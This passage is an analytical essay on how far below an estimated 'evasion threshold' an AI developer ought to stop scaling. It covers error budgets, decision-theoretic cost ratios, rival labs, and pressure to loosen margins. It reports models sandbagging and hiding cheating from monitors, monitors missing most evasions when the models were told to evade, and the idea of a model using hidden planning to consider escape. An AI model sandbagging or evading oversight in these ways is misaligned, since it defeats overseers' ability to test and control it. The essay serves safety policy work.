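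The stopping point also depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next jump will average 3.1 doublings, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. With a stopping point of 1.6 minutes, the risk of crossing the threshold then rises from 5% to about 11%, and the developer would have to stop at about 1 minute to bring it back to 5%. When the curves are hard to combine with a formula, a developer can have a computer draw a random value for each error thousands of times and count how often the total takes the model over the threshold.

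The calculation also assumes that the five errors are independent, which may not be true. A new architecture might cause a large jump, make existing elicitation methods work badly and weaken the monitors, all at once. If all five errors rose and fell together, their standard deviations would add up to 2.3 doublings, and the stopping point for a 5% risk would be 23 seconds. The right stopping point is probably between 23 seconds and 1.6 minutes, but there have been too few generations of models to estimate how closely the errors move together.

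### An allowance for unknown errors

These calculations cover only the errors that someone has thought of. The developer can add a further margin for unforeseen errors. An extra doubling would halve the stopping point, from 3 minutes to 1.5 in the first example.

Data can't determine the size of the allowance for unknown errors, because an error that evaluators had measured would get its own row and no longer be unknown. The record of past surprises offers some guidance. A developer whose forecasts have often been wrong by two doublings would find it hard to defend an allowance of a tenth of a doubling. But the record contains only the surprises people noticed, so it might omit a successful evasion, and the next surprise may have a different cause.

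The allowance is therefore a policy decision, and the developer should state it separately from the statistical terms. Otherwise, the developer could reduce the allowance whenever it ran more tests, even though repeating the same test provides no information about errors that the test doesn't cover.

### Raising the limit when detection improves

Suppose a developer builds a better monitor that doubles the evasion threshold from 32 minutes to 64. If the margin stays at 3.4 doublings, the stopping point also doubles, from 3 minutes to 6.

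If the improvement is not real, the developer has unknowingly used up a doubling of its margin. A model that scores 6 minutes would reach 36 minutes after the assumed elicitation gap, later gains and jump, which is over the old threshold even before any allowance for noise. Delaying the increase would slow the developer somewhat, but once it has trained the larger model, a low score from that model may no longer be trustworthy.

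The developer can instead raise the stopping point by only as much as the evidence supports. Suppose its best estimate of the improvement is one doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower 95% bound is 1 − 1.645 × 0.5, or 0.18 doublings, so the stopping point rises from 3 minutes to only 3.4. If further tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, it can rise to 5.4 minutes, close to the 6 minutes that a full doubling would allow.

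The verification has to include models that are trying to evade the new monitor. OpenAI tested the first layer of its production monitoring on coding tasks in which it had told Astra to sandbag. The monitor caught fewer than half of the cases when the instructions didn't mention evading detection, and 2.1% when they did. A developer that ran only the first kind of test would greatly overestimate how well its monitor catches models that try to evade it.

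A model might also behave more openly while people are testing a monitor than afterwards. OpenAI found that Astra could make its cheating harder to see when told to, but seemed unable to make it easier to see than usual. This is slightly reassuring, although a model could still behave normally during the test and hide its cheating later.

When a detection tool gets worse, the developer should lower the limit immediately, without waiting for the same standard of proof. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected were missing from long simulated cyberattacks by Astra. If a gap like that halved the threshold, the stopping point would fall from 3 minutes to 1.5.

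### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses?

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| The model's score | Measured, but partly with estimated human times |
| Noise | Measured |
| Elicitation gap | Partly measured, mostly on tasks other than evasion |
| Later gains | Estimated from other fields and past models |
| Jump between checks | Measured for past models, a guess for the next one |
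| Threshold | A guess |
| Unknown errors and tolerance | Policy decisions |

Even the measured inputs can differ a lot from the invented ones. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes, or a standard deviation of about 1.6 doublings, compared with the invented value of 0.5. With that much noise, the first calculation gives a stopping point of 53 seconds. The upper end of the interval is also almost twice the threshold, so a model that scored 3 minutes might conceivably have passed it already. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. It would matter less if the developer measured the threshold with the same tasks, because some of the error would then affect the horizon and the threshold equally.

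Redwood Research used an AI model's estimates of how long its mathematics problems would take people, and acknowledged that timing real people would be better. If every estimate is twice as long as it should be, the time measured for a model and a threshold measured on the same problems are both doubled, so the error cancels. It doesn't cancel if the developer sets the threshold by judging how long a person would need to plan an evasion.

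The example's elicitation gap of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, may be too small. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, adding a string of meaningless counting tokens after each question raised Astra's score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 90%. How many doublings this gain represents depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It would be about 2.4 doublings on the shallow curve fitted to Astra's results across many benchmarks, and about 0.8 on a curve three times as steep. However, the added tokens made little difference on several other benchmarks and lowered the score on one.

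The threshold is the weakest input. One commenter on that post argued that 4 minutes of hidden planning is more than enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could repeat this throughout a long task. Another thought that even 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to evade good monitors if AI companies were reasonably competent and the measured horizons were accurate. With the original margin of 3.4 doublings, a 4-minute threshold gives a stopping point of 23 seconds, and a 60-minute threshold gives 5.7 minutes.

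Experiments could narrow this range. Evaluators could tell models with different horizons to hide side tasks from the developer's full set of detection tools, then find the horizon at which the tools begin to miss too many of these tasks. They would need to repeat the experiment whenever the tools changed, and it would cover only the kinds of evasion they had thought to test.

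## How wide should the margin be, given what stopping costs?

A developer can estimate the probability that its next model will cross the evasion threshold. How high that probability must be to justify a halt depends on how bad it would be to stop too early or too late. A developer that stops too early gives up the benefits of a better model, while one that stops too late has a model whose tests it can no longer trust.

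Let *p* be the probability that the model will cross the threshold if scaling continues. Continuing has an average cost of *p* times the cost of stopping too late. Halting has an average cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of stopping too early. Under this standard rule from decision theory, the developer should halt when

*p* > cost of stopping too early / (cost of stopping too early + cost of stopping too late)

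If stopping late is 20 times as bad as stopping early, the cut-off is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The last column below applies each cut-off to the earlier probabilistic example, in which the detection tools become unreliable at around 32 minutes of work without written reasoning.

| Cost of a late stop relative to an early one | Halt if the chance of crossing exceeds | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 3.9 minutes |
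| 20 | 4.8% | 1.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 34 seconds |

Two people whose cost estimates differ by a factor of 500 would choose stopping points that differ by a factor of only about seven. The two thresholds that commenters on Astra's results suggested, 4 minutes and 60 minutes, differ by a factor of 15.

This result depends on the errors following a bell curve, in which extreme surprises are very rare. If there is a 10% chance that the next jump will be like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the stopping point falls from 3.9 to 3.4 minutes at a ratio of 2, but from 34 to 14 seconds at a ratio of 1,000. At very high ratios, the stopping point therefore depends most on estimates of rare events, for which there is the least data. Someone who also thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests miss a method of evasion altogether, whatever the score, would never continue with a cut-off of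 0.1%.

### Why people disagree about the ratio

The expected harm from stopping too late is an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which the model never tries to deceive anyone. Suppose an undetectable schemer would do 1,000 times as much harm as halting early. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 1% would treat stopping too late as 10 times as harmful as halting early, and would halt at a 9% chance of crossing the point where the model could evade its tests. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 50% would use a ratio of 500 and halt at 0.2%.

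So people who disagree about scheming will also disagree about the margin, but by less. In the example, the sceptic would stop at about 2 minutes and the colleague at about 40 seconds, which is close enough for them to compromise.

People also disagree about how much harm an early halt would do. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. In this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The ratio could then fall below 1, and the rule would permit scaling even if the model were more likely than not to cross the threshold. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes the milder point that halting and later resuming in a worse position seems like a blunder.

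Both sources discuss pauses in general, not safety margins. A halt that ends when detection tools improve might frighten investors less than an indefinite one. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week training delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors don't mind delays.

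A halt also leaves existing models in use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* expects current capabilities to support years of innovation and growth as companies build more data centres. If they are right, an early halt mostly delays the benefits of stronger models, and its cost depends on how long it lasts. A late stop that costs 20 times as much as a six-month early halt costs five times as much as a two-year one, which would raise the cut-off from 5% to 17%.

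The developer bears much of the cost of halting early, while halting late could harm everyone. Even an honest developer may therefore choose a lower ratio than the public would. This is a reason to let someone else set the ratio, as fisheries councils do for overfishing.

### Stopping well short

The best argument for a wide margin is that stopping too early is easier to correct than stopping too late. A developer that stops too early can resume when better tools show that the model was weaker than it feared. If it stops too late, it may never find out, because the model may be able to evade the next tests as well. Meanwhile, the developer may give the model more access and use it to build the systems that test its successors.

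Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected. When an OpenAI model reached the internet in September, for example, the training run failed to stop automatically. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is criticising plans that only block dangerous releases. He doesn't propose a margin below an evasion threshold, but his point also applies to one.

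In OpenAI's November proposal, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That position also implies a very high ratio, but they didn't translate it into a margin.

A wider margin makes the halt begin earlier, and how much earlier depends on how fast models are improving. On the old trend in reasoning without written steps, adding one doubling to the margin would make the halt begin about a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra gained about three doublings over GPT-5.6 Sol within a few months, and at that pace an extra doubling would make it begin only weeks earlier. Rapid progress makes a wide margin more necessary, but it also reduces the time lost by adding one.

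### What models near the threshold can teach

One argument for a narrow margin is that weak models teach researchers little about scheming because they are too weak to do it well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), provides a premise for this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models weren't capable of significant deception or cheating, and that studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By extension, the most capable models below the threshold should be the most useful to study.

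Halting early could also delay cures for people who are sick now. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

Amodei wants to slow progress, however, and isn't arguing for a narrow margin. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he's right, developers can still learn a lot from the models they already have. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is at least as good a reason to spend more time on models like today's as to train stronger ones.

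Evidence also becomes harder to collect close to the threshold. If the threshold is 50 on the number line from 0 to 100, a model at 45 would get past the detection tools in almost half its attempts. Researchers would miss nearly half of the behaviour they had scaled the model to observe, unless they could tell what it did some other way. Password-locked models can provide some of the same evidence.

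In practice, Google comes closest to a narrow margin, since its alert thresholds lie only slightly below its critical levels.

### Better detectors instead of a lower ceiling

OpenAI's proposal would let capability limits rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the limits on near-term progress, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This approach is attractive because a developer can have stronger models at the same level of risk. With better detectors, the cut-off stays at a 5% chance of crossing, but models reach it at a higher score. Better detectors can also make a late stop less harmful, because somebody is more likely to notice that it came late.

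A halt can also free staff for safety work. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The hope of better detectors is no substitute for a margin now, because detection has to keep up with the models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman warning that monitoring of written reasoning may become less effective. Suppose models gain one doubling a year and better tools raise the threshold by half a doubling a year. A margin of 3.4 doublings would then last almost seven years, but one more jump like Astra's would use up nearly all of it in a single release.

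### Judging each model separately

Altman describes a more flexible approach in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, in which OpenAI judges each major reinforcement learning run on its own safety case. He argues that older company policies focused too much on finished models.

Case-by-case judgement can account for differences that a fixed margin does not. An evasive model on an isolated cluster can do less damage than the same model with internet access. If isolation made a late stop 5 times as bad as an early one, instead of 20 times, the cut-off would rise from 5% to 17%.

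Westover doubts that such reviews would stop anyone. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement without clear principles while under strong pressure to approve the model, and companies might continue dangerously with official approval.

His objection applies less to a model far below the evasion threshold, because the developer of that model can still use the simpler argument that the model couldn't deceive its testers if it tried. Choosing a fixed margin takes judgement too, but people make that judgement before they know which answer will be convenient. A developer could also combine the two approaches by letting reviewers widen the margin for a particular model but not narrow it.

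### If rivals keep going

At least one developer has changed its policy because of the argument against pausing alone. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped its commitment to pause, Firstpost reports. In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", according to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*.

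The decision rule shows how much this matters. Let *R* be the cost of a late stop relative to an early one, and *q* the chance that a rival will cross the threshold whatever the developer does. If the harm would be the same whoever caused it, and a second crossing would add nothing, halting avoids only part of the cost:

effective ratio = *R* × (1 − *q*)

If the ratio is 20 and there is a 90% chance that a rival crosses anyway, the effective ratio is 2, and the cut-off rises from 5% to 33%. A developer could accept that crossing would be disastrous and still choose a narrow margin because it expects someone else to cross.

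Those assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Two companies with models they can't test are probably more dangerous than one, which makes it more worthwhile for one company to halt even if the other continues. But if halting lets a more reckless company take the lead, the harm could be greater than if the careful company had continued.

The US and Chinese governments have given developers reasons to expect competition. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Both governments were rejecting a general slowdown, not any particular safety margin.

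Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he also wants the US government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, so his position leaves room for halting a particular model.

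A halt by one country or company may also slow its rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable technology to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race. If halting reduced the chance of a rival crossing from 90% to 50%, the effective ratio would be 10 and the cut-off 9%. Nobody has measured this effect, but assuming it is zero makes a halt look less useful than it is.

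Halting together would reduce the chance further. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a problem where each side does better by defecting, but both would do better by cooperating. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The tools would make it easier for several developers to stop at the same score, though the signatories didn't ask for an immediate pause or a safety margin.

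Critics of a joint halt say it could entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up, Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. This objection would apply less to a shared ceiling on evasion capability than to a freeze on all training, because companies below the ceiling could keep improving their models until they reached it. Smaller companies would still find the required tests harder to afford.

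### Pressure to shrink a margin once it binds

A developer gives up very little by setting a margin until a model reaches the stopping point. Then the developer has an expensive training run on hold and a strong incentive to decide that its original estimates were too cautious. Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment less than two and a half years after publishing it. 80,000 Hours notes that since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

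Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still credits the company with changing its policy openly, which he considers much better than changing it silently just before a release. TechTrenches points out that outsiders can't check a pause a company declares for itself. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin the run.

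Amodei's proposals answer part of this. According to UA.News, he wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, and he says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. A developer could also commit to applying any increase in the margin immediately, but any reduction only to models whose training begins after the change. It then couldn't loosen the limit for a model it already had.

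Publishing the cost ratio would also let outsiders tell whether a margin had shrunk because the tests had improved or because the company had decided that stopping late mattered less.

### Margins so wide that people ignore them

A wide margin can fail in the opposite way, by causing unnecessary halts. If a developer halts when the chance of crossing is exactly 1 in 21, the halt will prove unnecessary 20 times out of 21. At a ratio of 1,000, it will prove unnecessary 1,000 times out of 1,001. Such halts can still be worthwhile, but managers and investors may lose patience after several in a row. A limit is also easy to dismiss as unrealistic when every leading model already exceeds it, and in the worked example, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have all passed a stopping point of 1.6 minutes.

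The developer can respond in stages instead of halting as soon as the model enters the margin. Suppose stopping too early costs 50 times as much as extra testing, and stopping too late costs 20 times as much as stopping too early. Stopping too late then costs 1,000 times as much as the extra testing, so the developer should begin that testing at a 0.1% chance of crossing and halt at 5%, provided that the testing would catch the problem in time. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, apply a similar principle to automated AI research, recommending that preparation begin now with policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown.

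Limited restrictions may achieve less than they appear to. In modelling by the AI Futures Project, a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve its successors postponed the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland says these estimates are highly uncertain and the first is probably slightly too low. They still suggest that stopping one large training run would gain little time to develop better detection tools if the developer kept improving its models in other ways.
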